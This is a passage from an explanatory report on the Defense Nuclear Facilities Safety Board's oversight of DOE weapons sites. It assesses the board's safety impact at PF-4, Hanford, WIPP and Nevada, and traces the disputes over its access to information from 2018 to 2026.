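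DOE has finished 11 of the 17 milestones in the plan that followed, including everything on aging infrastructure. The other six were still open, five of them overdue, when the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) sent the Secretary a list on October 17, 2025.

| Promised action | Latest due date | Days overdue on October 17, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New order on nuclear safety | March 31, 2025 | 200 |
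| Revised standard on hazard categories | June 8, 2025 | 131 |
| Revised standard on how DOE reviews safety bases | June 30, 2025 | 109 |
| Proposed rule adding the hazard standard to Part 830 | September 1, 2025 | 46 |
| Notice on facilities that used older versions of the hazard standard | September 1, 2025 | 46 |
| Paper on options for changing the regulations | One year after the new order | Not yet due |

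The last item appears to be the study that Granholm promised when she declined to commit to new rules. The study is not due until DOE issues the new order, which has been delayed by the pause in DOE's work on directives. DOE can therefore leave the question of amending Part 830 open indefinitely without formally refusing anything.

### What refusal cost each side

DOE's refusal of the tritium recommendation led to a public meeting, some letters, a report to Congress and some bad press. But DOE avoided a public plan with deadlines and went on with its own program. For almost four years, the board could not track that program against formal commitments. The refusal also showed future Secretaries that they could reject an entire recommendation without much consequence.

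It is less clear that the refusal delayed safety improvements. DOE accepted the board's other 2019 recommendation, on the Pantex warhead plant, and reported that it had finished that work in January 2024. The new tritium safety analysis took effect nine months later, although DOE had not accepted a recommendation for it. The two jobs were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. If DOE had agreed to a plan, the board might have gotten interim protection sooner for the tritium workers, who bore any extra risk in the meantime.

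DOE gave up less on the safety rules than its final acceptance suggests, because it had already published the rule the board opposed. The board got 11 completed milestones from the deal, more than it got from the tritium dispute.

DOE sent both final decisions to Congress. In December 2019, the month the board reaffirmed the tritium recommendation, Congress added workers to the board's mission. That made it harder to argue that workers were outside the board's concern, though DOE maintained that its refusal had never depended on that argument. DOE also said that Congress was supporting the replacement of the oldest tritium plant, which Leone put at roughly $600 million, with completion by the early 2030s. Neither step required DOE to do what the board had recommended. DOE's report for fiscal 2025 includes no implementation plan for the tritium recommendation, so if any committee pressed DOE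 to accept it, the effort did not succeed.

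## Did the board's work make the sites safer?

The board's work probably made the sites safer, but nobody can show this by counting accidents. The best evidence comes from cases where DOE changed a design, a safety analysis or a rule after the board objected. The evidence for physical repairs is weaker. In 2014 an accident closed the country's underground repository for weapons waste for about three years, and the board does not appear to have predicted it.

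### What would count as evidence

The ideal test would compare accidents at weapons sites under the board with accidents at similar sites outside it. Congress put most of the complex under the board in 1988 and added weapons assembly and testing in 1991, so no comparable group of sites stayed outside for long. GAO also describes the risks as high in consequence but low in probability, and a few decades is too short to measure a change in such rare accidents.

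As a hypothetical example, if each of 100 facilities had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a severe accident every year, the complex could expect 3.6 such accidents over 36 years, or 1.8 if the board's work halved the risk. But even if the board had changed nothing, the complex would have two accidents or fewer about 30 percent of the time by chance. If accidents were rarer, it would be even harder to tell from their number whether the board had reduced the risk.

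Timing makes it harder to credit safety gains to the board. Weapons production ended in 1992, which removed some hazards regardless of what the board did. DOE also often starts a repair before the board issues a recommendation, because the board's staff spend months asking questions first. DOE can then say it was already fixing the problem, as it did with the tritium buildings, while the board can say its questions prompted the fix. Both have a motive to claim credit. The board also assesses its own work in the yearly report it must send Congress on the improvements it has achieved.

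The remaining evidence is in documents, which are most convincing when DOE itself credits the board. In April 2024 the board wrote to DOE that cast iron pipe fittings generally do badly in earthquakes, and that a broken fitting can disable a sprinkler system just after the shaking stops. In 2025 DOE sent its sites a notice about these fittings that cited the board's letter, according to DNFSB's *NNSS Report for December 2025* (2026). By that December, the board's staff were asking a Nevada facility how it would deal with any it had. The notice is clearly linked to the letter, but it doesn't show that any site replaced its fittings.

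### Recommendation 95-2 and integrated safety management

Recommendation 95-2, from October 1995, probably had the widest reach. At the time DOE ran separate programs for fire, radiation, accidental chain reactions and other hazards. A crew could satisfy each of them without anyone asking whether the whole job was safe. The board urged DOE to plan safety as part of the work, with more effort where the hazard was greater.

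DOE accepted the board's recommendation, adopted a policy on "integrated safety management" in 1996 and began writing it into its contracts in 1997. Under the policy, a contractor has to define the work, identify its hazards, set controls, do the work within those controls, and use what it learns to improve the next job. Offenhauer presents the system as the core of the board's longer-term work.

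The board almost certainly caused this change, because DOE created the policy to carry out the board's recommendation. The policy's effect on safety is harder to judge. Injury rates at DOE sites fell over the next decade, but they fell across American industry too. A contractor can also have an approved description of its safety system and still skip a step when doing the work. Both the laboratory that packed the drum behind the 2014 accident and the repository that received it were working under integrated safety management.

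### Recommendation 2009-2 and the Los Alamos plutonium building

The clearest numbers come from PF-4, the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos, where workers make plutonium parts for warheads. By 2007 geologists had concluded that the ground there could shake harder than the building's designers had assumed. In October 2009 the board issued Recommendation 2009-2 over the risk of a fire after a strong earthquake. DOE estimated the public dose from such a fire at more than 2,500 rem, over 100 times its 25-rem guideline, even with the safety controls counted.

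NNSA had already approved the analysis with that figure in it. The best reason to think the board made a difference is that DOE knew the number and was still operating the building. After the recommendation, the laboratory removed flammable material, moved plutonium into sturdier containers and strengthened parts of the structure. A revised analysis in 2011 put the dose below the guideline. In June 2012 the board objected that the new analysis rested on favorable assumptions. The board estimated the dose at more than 100 rem, over four times the guideline.

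Even by the board's figures, the estimated dose was far lower than in 2009. But the totals combine reductions from having less material to burn with reductions from changes in analysts' assumptions, and only the first kind makes people in the nearby town safer.

The argument over assumptions was still going on in October 2025. On October 10, the board published another review of PF-4's safety analysis, and the Arms Control Association quotes its finding that several safety considerations "depend on assumptions that cannot be technically verified." The board also found that DOE was putting new production capability ahead of safety infrastructure. DOE had delayed improvements to gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which people handle plutonium through built-in gloves, and to post-earthquake fire protection, according to the review. Congress wants the building to produce 30 plutonium cores a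 year by 2030.

DOE and the board also disagree about how to keep radioactive smoke inside a building. The board has long favored active confinement, in which fans pull the air through filters and count as safety equipment. DOE prefers passive confinement, which relies on the building and needs no power but might let unfiltered air escape after an accident. The board's approach is better if the fans survive, but DOE's has fewer parts that can fail in an earthquake.

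NNSA has since brought some of the paperwork up to date. Early in 2026 it approved a new study of the site's earthquake hazard, which had taken many years and replaced a 2009 version, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) for the week of May 22. In February it also approved a new safety basis for PF-4, according to Exchange Monitor's *Los Alamos gets plutonium safety basis approved by NNSA, DNFSB says* (2026).

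Fires have continued at PF-4, where one broke out in a glovebox on June 15, 2026, during a furnace test with nonnuclear material (Nuclear News, *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion*, 2026). The board counted it as the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023 (Horwath, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, 2026).

Most of PF-4's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression that DOE's standards specify. Around 2017 site managers decided to justify other arrangements with detailed fire evaluations. The laboratory did not keep those evaluations up to date, and in late June 2026 DNFSB inspectors reported that managers were changing the work done in the gloveboxes without a proper evaluation. Seventeen years after Recommendation 2009-2, the board's inspectors were still finding basic gaps in fire protection, even though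 the estimated dose had fallen.

### Recommendation 2011-1 and the Hanford waste treatment plant

At Hanford, DOE is building a plant to turn the waste in the underground tanks into glass. In 2010 whistleblowers on the project warned that parts of the design were unsafe. One concern was that the plant's vessels might not mix the waste well enough, which could let plutonium settle in one place and hydrogen build up.

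The board's technical staff confirmed the whistleblowers' warnings, according to Malone in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*. The board then issued two recommendations, 2010-2 on mixing and 2011-1 on the project's safety culture, meaning whether people could raise a problem without suffering for it. The board concluded that managers at DOE and the contractor were discouraging staff from pressing technical concerns.

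Congress held hearings, and Malone credits the board's intervention with changes to the plant's design. The Justice Department later accused the whistleblowers' employers of using defective equipment and of illegally lobbying to weaken federal oversight of their work. The companies denied the accusations and settled for $125 million in 2016, with more than $31 million going to the three whistleblowers. In 2020, after admitting they had overbilled, the companies agreed to a second settlement of $57 million.

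The settlements support the whistleblowers' credibility, but they do not show that the culture improved. When DOE's own safety office surveyed the project in early 2012, some groups of workers said they still feared retaliation. Culture is hard to fix through an implementation plan, because DOE can complete the plan's training courses and surveys while employees still keep quiet.

It is easier to credit the board with making the sites safer through design changes. Engineers can change a drawing at modest cost, but they cannot easily change a vessel once radioactive waste has been through it. The board does much of its work at the design stage. In fiscal 2024, for example, it questioned the assumption, in the design of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River, that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any dose. GAO reports that other DOE plutonium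 plants are not designed on that assumption. If DOE changes the design, accident statistics will not show the benefit.

### The 2014 release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant is a repository in a salt formation deep under New Mexico. On February 5, 2014, a salt-hauling truck caught fire underground, and the smoke forced everyone out. Nine days later, in a separate event, a drum of waste burst and released plutonium and americium, some of which reached the surface. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum's nitrate salts with an organic, wheat-based cat litter as an absorbent, and the mixture heated up. More than 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material. The repository did not receive waste again until 2017, and the recovery cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

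The board has a better defense on the truck fire than on the drum. DOE's investigators found that the board and others had already pointed out weaknesses in fire protection, maintenance and emergency management at the repository, which managers had left unresolved for long periods.

The board does not appear to have warned anyone about the drum. It had inspectors stationed at Los Alamos and could review the waste work there, but the mistake was in a packing procedure that looked routine. A staff of about 110 can only sample the work at some 100 facilities, and a chemical error in one procedure can easily fall outside the sample.

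The board responded with Recommendation 2014-1, on emergency preparedness across the complex. Its advice could reduce the harm from almost any kind of future accident, but it came too late for this one. Neither a single accident nor a decade without one is enough to prove whether the board was effective.

### Faults under the Nevada laboratory

The staff's work at PULSE, the underground laboratory in Nevada, is an example of what the board does between recommendations. Without safety controls, an unplanned explosion there could give people beyond the site a dose near or above DOE's 25-rem guideline, and workers 100 meters away more than 100 rem.

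While reviewing plans for two expansion projects in 2023 and 2024, the board's staff noticed references to geological faults. A 1989 report had placed the laboratory in ground young enough for the faults to be active. Sprayed concrete now covers most of the tunnel walls, so the staff walked the one tunnel where rock was still exposed, asked the site's geologists what they had seen before the rest was covered, and looked at a related fault at the surface. They found more than 50 places where the site's map showed faults. In a report that the board sent to the Secretary in July 2024, the staff warned that a fault might shift the tunnel by 17 feet or more. The safety analysis had not treated this as a separate accident because the contractor assumed that falling equipment would be worse.

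DOE bases its earthquake designs for the site on a federal database that lists only faults with evidence of recent movement. The faults at PULSE are not in it, partly because nobody has studied them closely enough to know whether they have moved recently, and this lack of data benefits the project.

Hruby (2024), then head of NNSA, replied that the faults could be anywhere from about 11 million years old to recent enough to count as active, and that the design allowed for earthquakes from unmapped sources. Both points were reasonable. She also disclosed that on July 17, eight days before the board's letter, DOE had permanently exempted the new projects from its stricter earthquake design requirements. Engineers could design to a lower category and halve the assumed shaking because of the depth. That reduction makes sense for waves arriving from a distant fault but is harder to defend for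 a fault that runs through the tunnel.

Two years later the board's specialists said that DOE had taken no substantive action on the faults. Other parts of the letter have had mixed results:

- NNSA still lacks a shipping container that would protect the explosive package from fire and electricity on its way underground. The board had raised this in 2018 and 2021. Hruby said that procurement would begin once there was money, and DNFSB staff were still describing the need in early 2026.
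- Los Alamos qualified a larger steel vessel for containing the experiments on February 3, 2026, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Activity Report* (2026).
- The contractor dropped a fire extinguishing system from one of the projects after NNSA approved an exemption. A condition of approval calls for further fire studies, which must reach NNSA's field office by April 2, 2027, DNFSB staff reported.

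The dropped extinguishing system is the most worrying item, because in 2024 DOE was counting on it as one of the controls after an earthquake. On paper, at least, the project now has one fewer safeguard than when the board wrote.

The staff did influence the documents. They raised problems with one project's safety analysis in March 2023, and by that October the contractor had fixed some of the same problems in its draft for the other project. It agreed to address most of the rest. The staff had more success when the remedy was a better analysis than when it needed its own funding.

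The same pattern holds at the Device Assembly Facility, elsewhere on the Nevada site, where workers join the explosive to the nuclear material. In March 2019 the board's chairman, Bruce Hamilton, wrote that the building was operating without accounting for an increase in the estimated earthquake hazard. Leone's *DNFSB Stands By Claim That Nevada Plutonium Storage Spot is At Risk* reports that the board stood by its letter after DOE replied that the plutonium there was safe. Hamilton was not quick to criticize DOE, since he voted against the tritium recommendation that same year.

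By June 2024 the contractor had formally determined that the building's earthquake evaluation raised a safety question outside what DOE had approved (Thangavelu, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Report for June 2024*, 2024). Some of the structures do not meet the required earthquake standard. In March 2026 the contractor sent NNSA a revised recovery plan that includes refining the calculations and possibly reinforcing the building (DNFSB, *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026*, 2026). So the board was largely right in 2019, but seven years later the contractor was still deciding whether to reinforce the building.

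### The Savannah River laboratory fire of October 28, 2026

The board's one-page report on the glovebox fire at Savannah River National Laboratory shows another kind of influence. The fire started in residue that workers were trying to remove from filters. Officials declared a site emergency shortly after 5 p.m., closed the entrances and restricted rail, river and air traffic nearby. They lifted the order by 9:45 p.m. and reported no detectable contamination, according to Commander (2026), in *Savannah River Nuclear Site Fire*.

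The updates that Commander quoted that evening dealt with roads, barricades and shifts. The public learned from the board that the extinguishing system had failed to put out the fire. La Nación reported that the worker who breathed the gas had irritated skin and eyes and was short of breath for a time. Without the board's page, outside experts would have had little more than the official assurance that the public was never at risk.

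Publishing what went wrong is useful, but it is not the same as preventing it. The board's inspectors had reported a lapse at the laboratory in DNFSB's *Savannah River Site Activity Report for Week Ending March 6, 2026* (2026). During renovation of the laboratory's glass shop, someone had removed several ceiling tiles, which affected a safety system. This was a different problem in a different room, so calling it a warning about the October fire would be a stretch. The laboratory's own shift manager and fire engineer had found the missing tiles after an employee asked to work in the area.

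NNSA might well have reviewed its emergency plans without the board, as any operator would after a four-hour shutdown. A better test of the board's influence will be whether the laboratory changes how it tries out a new process before scaling it up, since the workers had previously done the job only with far smaller amounts.

### Does the board add cost and repeat DOE's own work?

DOE and its contractors have long complained that the board slows projects down and repeats DOE's own reviews. A version of this complaint was behind the 2017 proposal to abolish the board. NNSA also said that answering a recommendation about the tritium buildings would duplicate work already under way.

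The complaint has some basis. DOE has its own safety offices, field staff who approve each safety basis, and contractors with their own engineers, and these people do find problems. In 2022, for instance, an NNSA assessment found that the steel vessels used at PULSE did not meet several requirements of the engineering code for high-pressure vessels. Answering the board also takes time away from other safety work. The 3,000 documents DOE supplied in fiscal 2025 show that the burden is real, but not how large it is.

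Delay can be dangerous, because while engineers argue over Hanford's treatment plant, the waste stays in old tanks, some of which have leaked. An outside reviewer who asks for another study is not held responsible for leaks in the meantime. Congress recognized this problem when it required the board to consider feasibility and barred its design reviews from delaying construction.

But the board's reviews often cover questions that the internal ones leave unanswered. After the 2022 finding about the vessels, the contractor changed the requirement so that the vessels would meet it. The board's staff then asked how the change affected the worst accident a vessel might have to contain, which nobody had worked out. In reply, NNSA explained each departure from the code, including a test in which a representative vessel must withstand 125 percent of the planned explosive charge. The requirement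 may have been a poor fit for a vessel that workers use only once, and NNSA's engineers may have been right. But they had to explain their reasoning, which outsiders can now check.

Similarly, the site's geologists had mapped the faults at PULSE for decades before the board's staff asked whether they were active, and DOE had calculated the dose at PF-4 before the board objected to it. In both cases insiders had the information, but they also had a program to run. Internal reviewers work for the same Secretary who needs the experiments done and the plutonium cores delivered, so a second review by people without that stake does more than repeat the first.

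The board costs about $42 million a year, and the recovery from one burst drum cost several times that. If the board prevents one accident of that size every decade or so, it roughly pays for itself, even before counting the benefits to anyone's health. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of advocacy groups, went further in September 2025, writing that the board's recommendations had saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and by leading DOE to modify facilities or not build them. That claims too much, because nobody can identify the accidents that would have happened without the board.

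## How was the board's access challenged in 2018 and restored by 2022?

In May 2018 DOE issued an order that let its own officials decide much of what the board could see. Congress overruled most of it in December 2019, DOE rewrote the order in June 2020, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement on how access would work day to day. The agencies never clearly settled who decides whether the board's staff need a piece of information, and DOE reopened the dispute over access in March 2026.

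### The access clause

The board's staff learn about hazards by reading DOE's documents, sitting in on its meetings and walking through its buildings. *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, section 2286c of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to "fully cooperate" with the board and give it "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever facilities, personnel and information "the Board considers necessary" for its work. The last phrase matters most because it lets the board decide what is necessary.

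The Secretary may refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or access authorization, or who does not need it for their duties. Both tests apply to each person individually. The Secretary could refuse to show a warhead drawing to one of the board's accountants, for example, but would struggle to justify refusing it to a cleared engineer reviewing how Pantex dismantles that warhead.

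If the Secretary refuses a written request, DOE must tell the board in writing. Every January and July, the board and the Secretary must each report such refusals to the congressional defense committees, and the Secretary must give the reasons. The board may not publish anything that the law protects from disclosure.

Contractors have a weaker duty to cooperate, limited to what their contracts require or what they consent to. They employ most of the people at the sites, so the board's access depends heavily on what DOE writes into those contracts.

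Much of this wording is recent. Until December 2019, the Secretary had to give the board "ready access," and neither agency had to report refusals. The law already included the two grounds for refusal, but as a power to keep information "provided to the Board" from unauthorized people. A lawyer could read that as a rule about who could handle a document once the board had it, not about whether the board should get it.

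### Why DOE wanted a new order

From 1996, DOE staff dealt with the board under a manual that DOE had developed with the board's help. By 2018 they were using the 2001 edition. DOE had two main reasons for replacing the manual, according to GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), a review Congress requested.

DOE thought the manual was out of date and in places wrong. Under the manual, the board could accept or reject DOE's implementation plans, an authority Congress never gave it. That is probably why the board's calendars record it "approving" plans. DOE staff had tried to replace the manual in 2006, 2009 and 2011 without success.

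The second reason was deregulation. In February 2017 the president ordered agencies to review their regulations, and DOE treated the manual as a regulation. In April, the directors of DOE's national laboratories complained that DOE had let the board become the de facto regulator of all its operations, including work unrelated to weapons. In September the Deputy Secretary authorized a "realignment" of DOE's dealings with the board, to make the laboratories more efficient and cut costs.

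The directors' complaint had some merit, but much of it was about DOE's own practices. They wanted DOE to stop applying the board's recommendations to facilities that the board doesn't oversee. DOE could have done that without changing the board's access to defense nuclear facilities.

DOE wrote the new order without the board, on the grounds that it was an internal document. The head of NNSA sent the board's chairman a draft on April 26, 2018, and he replied on May 7 with informal suggestions. NNSA accepted some of them, but not the ones about which facilities and people the board could concern itself with. DOE issued Order 140.1 on May 14, 18 days after the board first saw a draft.

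### What DOE changed in Order 140.1

DOE repeated the Secretary's duty to provide "ready access" but dropped the words "as the Board considers necessary," leaving DOE to judge what access was necessary. GAO concluded that this conflicted with the law as it then stood.

DOE exempted facilities rated Hazard Category 3 or lower from the order. It promised only to show the board, on request, why it had rated a facility below Category 2. The significant consequences of an accident at a Category 3 facility would stay close to the accident. At a Category 2 facility they could spread across the site, and at a Category 1 facility, the most dangerous kind, they could extend off the site.

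In the *DOE Order 140.1 Slide Deck* (2018), the board's staff estimated that the order could limit oversight to 29 percent of defense nuclear facilities. That would be about 45 of the more than 150 facilities the board counted in 2020. The staff also thought the board would have no role at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, where a drum had burst in 2014.

DOE officials justified the exemption by saying that accidents at facilities in the low hazard categories could hurt only workers on the site, whom the board was not responsible for protecting. But by DOE's definitions the same is largely true of Category 2, so this reasoning would also have exempted most of the facilities the order left under the board's oversight.

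DOE defined "public health and safety" as the health and safety of people beyond the site boundary. *Public Comment on Nuclear Safety Board's Access to Information* (2018), from the watchdog group POGO, objected that DOE was using this definition to shrink the board's mandate. At a site the size of Hanford, an accident could kill workers in the next building without harming anyone DOE counted as the public.

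Even so, this was DOE's best legal argument, because Congress had never defined "public." A DOE lawyer had made it in 2012, and after issuing the order DOE drafted, but never finished, a legal opinion based partly on how the Atomic Energy Act defines "public liability."

DOE's past practice undercut the argument. The board had claimed responsibility for workers since its first annual report, in 1991. DOE described this responsibility in its reports to Congress from 1992 to 2015, and it accepted at least seven recommendations about worker safety without questioning the board's right to make them. An agency may change its position if it gives a reasoned explanation, but GAO found that DOE had not given one.

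DOE officials could refuse, case by case, to give the board documents that were "predecisional," meaning written before a final decision, or otherwise privileged. They could also keep the board's staff out of meetings about such drafts. DOE had occasionally raised this objection before, but the law contained no such exception. The exception could have shut the board out of much of its design work, since nearly every useful document at that stage is a draft.

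DOE could also refuse to give the board information if releasing it would violate the Privacy Act, which limits what agencies may disclose about individuals. The old manual had let DOE send the board personnel and radiation exposure records when the board needed them. Exposure records show how much radiation each worker has received, so they can help reveal safety problems.

DOE required contractors and civil servants to get approval from headquarters before answering questions from the board's inspectors, according to ExchangeMonitor. Inspectors and contractors at Los Alamos, Savannah River and Pantex told GAO that it was unclear whether contractor staff could still talk to the board without a federal official in the room.

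DOE did little to clear this up. Training consisted mainly of a videoconference, and some contractor staff at Hanford, Savannah River and Pantex had missed it or never heard of it. In January 2020, 20 months after DOE issued the order, one contractor's liaison at Hanford had only recently learned of it, and another said their company was not yet following it. The order therefore affected some sites much more than others.

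### Refusals at Pantex

The clearest loss of access was at Pantex. Before technicians there work on a type of warhead, specialists study whether the tools, procedures and training are good enough to prevent an accident with the explosive. They hear briefings, watch demonstrations, deliberate and write a report. DOE and board reports from 1993 to 2018 mention the board's staff sitting in on these studies, including the deliberations.

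In May 2018 a senior NNSA official told the board's technical director by email that staff could no longer attend the deliberations. The board's chairman later said the refusal came in March, before DOE issued the order, so some NNSA officials may have been starting to restrict access regardless of the order.

People in a group like this may speak more freely without an outsider listening. But the final report contains only what the group agreed to write down. An observer can also hear which worries someone raised and the others dismissed, and whether the others had good reason to dismiss them.

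After excluding the board's staff for about two years, NNSA let them back in on April 23, 2020, as a trial, on condition that they only observe. It reserved the right to exclude them again if the chairman of a study group asked.

### The hearings

At the board's public hearing on August 28, 2018, Deputy Secretary of Energy Dan Brouillette testified that the old manual had blurred the line between DOE, which owns and regulates the sites, and its outside advisers. The same day, local governments near the sites asked DOE to pause the order until they and the public could comment (Energy Communities Alliance, *ECA publishes letter to DOE regarding new policy on DNFSB*, 2018).

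In September the board wrote to Secretary Rick Perry that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" its authority. In *DOE Order 140.1 (SOE)*, the version of the letter he signed as acting chairman, Hamilton (2018) offered to work with DOE on revisions if Perry suspended the order. He also announced two more hearings. The board sent its complaint to the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees as well.

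All the members agreed, according to Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). Their agreement was unusual, since reviewers that year blamed much of the agency's trouble on feuding among the members, and it made the complaint harder for DOE to dismiss as partisan.

At a second hearing, on November 28, Assistant Secretary Anne White, who ran DOE's cleanup office, said the order directed DOE's personnel, not the board. That was true, but the order could still restrict the board's work because those personnel controlled the board's access to documents and facilities. In December Perry wrote that the order did not reduce the board's legal authority or hinder its work. He also argued that the Atomic Energy Act distinguishes between radiation doses to the public and to workers.

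DOE did not suspend the order. In April 2019 Hamilton told a House subcommittee that all the board members thought the order directly conflicted with a plain reading of the law. He warned that it could stop the board from overseeing how DOE prevents accidental chain reactions, which mostly endanger the workers DOE had just excluded from its definition of the public.

### What Congress enacted

In June 2019 a Senate committee asked GAO to review the order. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020, the yearly defense policy law, took effect on December 20, 2019, ten months before GAO reported. In it, Congress addressed DOE's main changes almost one by one.

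| Issue | Law before December 2019 | Order 140.1, May 2018 | Law since December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges what the board needs | The board | DOE | The board |
| Standard of access | "Ready" | "Ready" | "Prompt and unfettered" |
| Facilities | All defense nuclear facilities | Hazard Categories 1 and 2 | All, whatever their category |
| People protected | The "public," undefined | People beyond the site boundary | The public, employees and contractors |
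| Drafts and deliberations | No exception | DOE may refuse, case by case | The board may see them but not publish them |
| Personal records | No exception | DOE may refuse if release would violate the Privacy Act | No exception |

Congress protected the board's access to drafts indirectly, by barring the board from publishing deliberative information that DOE provides. That ban makes sense only if the board is entitled to receive the information, and both GAO and the board read it this way. An explicit grant of access would have left less room for dispute.

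GAO found in October 2020 that most of the changes to the law confirmed rights the board already had. DOE replied that GAO had shown no basis for calling the order inconsistent with the old law. GAO answered that some of the order's provisions contradicted the old law's text or had no counterpart in it. On workers and the Pantex meetings, GAO found that the order conflicted with long-standing practice rather than with the wording of the statute.

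### Order 140.1A

Brouillette was the Secretary by the time DOE had to respond. Congress had told DOE to work with the board on the board's specific concerns, but DOE drafted the changes alone and sent the board a copy on February 26, 2020. Two days later the board's chairman wrote that the draft would "satisfactorily resolve the statutory concerns." DOE issued it as Order 140.1A on June 15.

DOE removed the provisions that GAO had found inconsistent with the law and added the phrase "prompt and unfettered." It also dropped the rule on headquarters approval, ExchangeMonitor reported. DOE's catalogue entry for the order (2020) no longer lists Category 3 facilities among the exemptions. Most of the remaining exemptions follow the law. One of them, for "functions relating to the safety of atomic weapons," is hard to apply at Pantex, where the hazard to workers comes from the weapon they are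 taking apart.

DOE also did not restore the manual's instructions on when to consult the board's staff while writing an implementation plan. The lack of instructions had already caused trouble with Recommendation 2019-1, on safety controls at Pantex. DOE wrote its first plan without talking to the board's staff, who found it did not meet the recommendation's purpose. After a public meeting in December 2019, DOE agreed to write another. The two staffs talked often during the rewrite, and in September 2020 the board said the new plan addressed its concerns. An NNSA official at Pantex told GAO that involving the board earlier would have saved work.

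Meanwhile the board encouraged its staff to use their stronger rights, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Urges Staff to Delve Deeper Into Nuke Sites* (2020). In a March 2020 memo, it told them that the Secretary could refuse access to an individual but not to the board as a whole.

### The 2022 agreement

GAO recommended that the two agencies put their working arrangements in writing, and both agreed. House and Senate committees also told them to. They signed a memorandum of understanding on February 17, 2022, and a supplementary agreement on June 1. The supplement was 19 pages long, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE, DNFSB nail down details of board oversight* (2022).

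The memorandum covers the board's access to facilities, personnel and information, and how the agencies communicate. DOE pledged full cooperation and acknowledged that the board could see deliberative information. In 2024 it updated its staff guide to the order with links to both documents (DOE 2024).

The agreement also affected daily routines:

- **Meetings.** The board's staff had a long-standing practice of listening in on certain NNSA meetings about safety. When NNSA withdrew some of those invitations in 2026, the board called this inconsistent with the memorandum.
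- **Databases.** NNSA's Nevada office gave the staff electronic access to existing site databases in accordance with the supplement, according to DNFSB (2026). The staff could look things up without filing a request for each document.
- **Draft directives.** DOE promised timely word of planned changes to its safety regulations and directives, and a place for the board in its internal system for commenting on drafts. DNFSB (2026) describes this commitment in a letter to the Secretary about DOE's standards.

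The promise about drafts had practical results. In 2024 the board's staff commented on NNSA's directive for the warhead studies at Pantex, whose deliberations had been closed to them in 2018. NNSA included most of their suggestions in the new version, issued in April 2025. It also adopted most of their suggestions for a standard on explosives safety.

But the board could only comment. In December 2024 DOE revised its quality assurance order, removing requirements for safety software and no longer requiring the nuclear industry's standard. The board objected the next month that this could make safety controls less reliable, and by March 2026 DOE had shown no interest in changing the order.

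### What the agencies left unresolved

In 2020 GAO warned that the agencies did not agree on when a person does not "need" information. The board thought the test applied to individuals. DOE had no written interpretation and had copied the statute's words into both versions of its order without explaining them. But some DOE and NNSA lawyers suggested that the Secretary could refuse access for reasons beyond the usual need-to-know rule.

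The disagreement matters because DOE could block a whole review by asking whether each staff member's duties require the information. If the Secretary decides that a subject is outside the board's authority, nobody on the board's staff has duties that require information about it. The Secretary could then refuse every engineer without claiming a power to refuse the board itself. On the board's reading, this would be unlawful because Congress left it to the board to decide what information it needs.

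GAO had urged the agencies to write a shared understanding of this provision into their agreement. In 2025 GAO considered its recommendation implemented and described the memorandum as a joint effort to resolve different readings of Order 140.1A. It did not say that the agencies had agreed on the meaning of "need." If they had, that agreement did not last, because in a March 2026 memorandum DOE again told field staff to withhold information when they doubted the board's authority.

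DOE also refused GAO's recommendation to train staff more thoroughly on the new order, saying that the right people already understood it. This was doubtful so soon after GAO had found a liaison at Hanford who barely knew about the old order. Site staff who are unsure of the rules can easily protect themselves by sending the board's question to their superiors and waiting.

Congress did little to prevent that kind of delay. It set no deadline for "prompt" access, and the two agencies have to report a request to Congress only if the Secretary denies it. The law has no provision for cases where DOE fails to answer.

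## Why has the board been refused access since 2025?

The Department of Energy (DOE) has refused the board access mainly because it claims the right to decide which requests fall within the board's authority. Two senior officials put that claim in writing on March 10, 2026. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had been withdrawing access for six weeks, and some of the board's requests had gone unanswered since October 2025. In July 2026 the board told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history." The statute supports the board on most of the disputed points, but DOE holds the documents the board has asked to see.

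### From late answers to refusals

DOE refused none of the board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 33 No. 28*. It answered 181 requests in fiscal 2025, which ended in September. Access problems at NNSA's sites began the next month.

One of the board's first unmet requests concerned plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. In August 2025 the acting head of NNSA set up a team to improve pit production. Its charter covered reducing safety basis requirements and re-examining the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. The board's staff asked for the team's draft action plan by October 24 and never received it. NNSA also declined to discuss the staff's concerns about fire protection at PULSE, the underground laboratory in Nevada. By the time the board complained to the Secretary on October 17, NNSA had already gone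 ahead, and the discussion would no longer have been useful.

On January 6, 2026, the board reported to Congress that DOE had not formally denied it anything but was answering late. The report listed five overdue items, and DOE supplied one of them in the next six months.

NNSA then began withdrawing access the staff already had. On January 28 it refused to let them back onto a regular safety call with its sites. The next day its Nevada office stopped sending them operations reports, and in February it cut off their access to site databases. The staff got no notice of either step. Further withdrawals followed in March, after DOE's memorandum.

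On April 29, Patricia Lee, the board's only member, sent Energy Secretary Chris Wright a letter listing the problems and asking for a reply within 30 days. The memorandum and the board's legal objections were attached. The board received no reply. On June 2, after the deadline had passed, NNSA refused three more requests and confirmed a fourth refusal. Lee reported all of this to Congress in a letter on July 10 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

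### The eight explicit denials

The July report counts eight explicit denials, meaning requests that DOE staff turned down in so many words or met only with redacted copies.

| What the board's staff wanted | Type | What NNSA did in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bimonthly safety and operations call with NNSA sites | Meeting | Refused to restore access, January 28 | For NNSA staff and contractors only |
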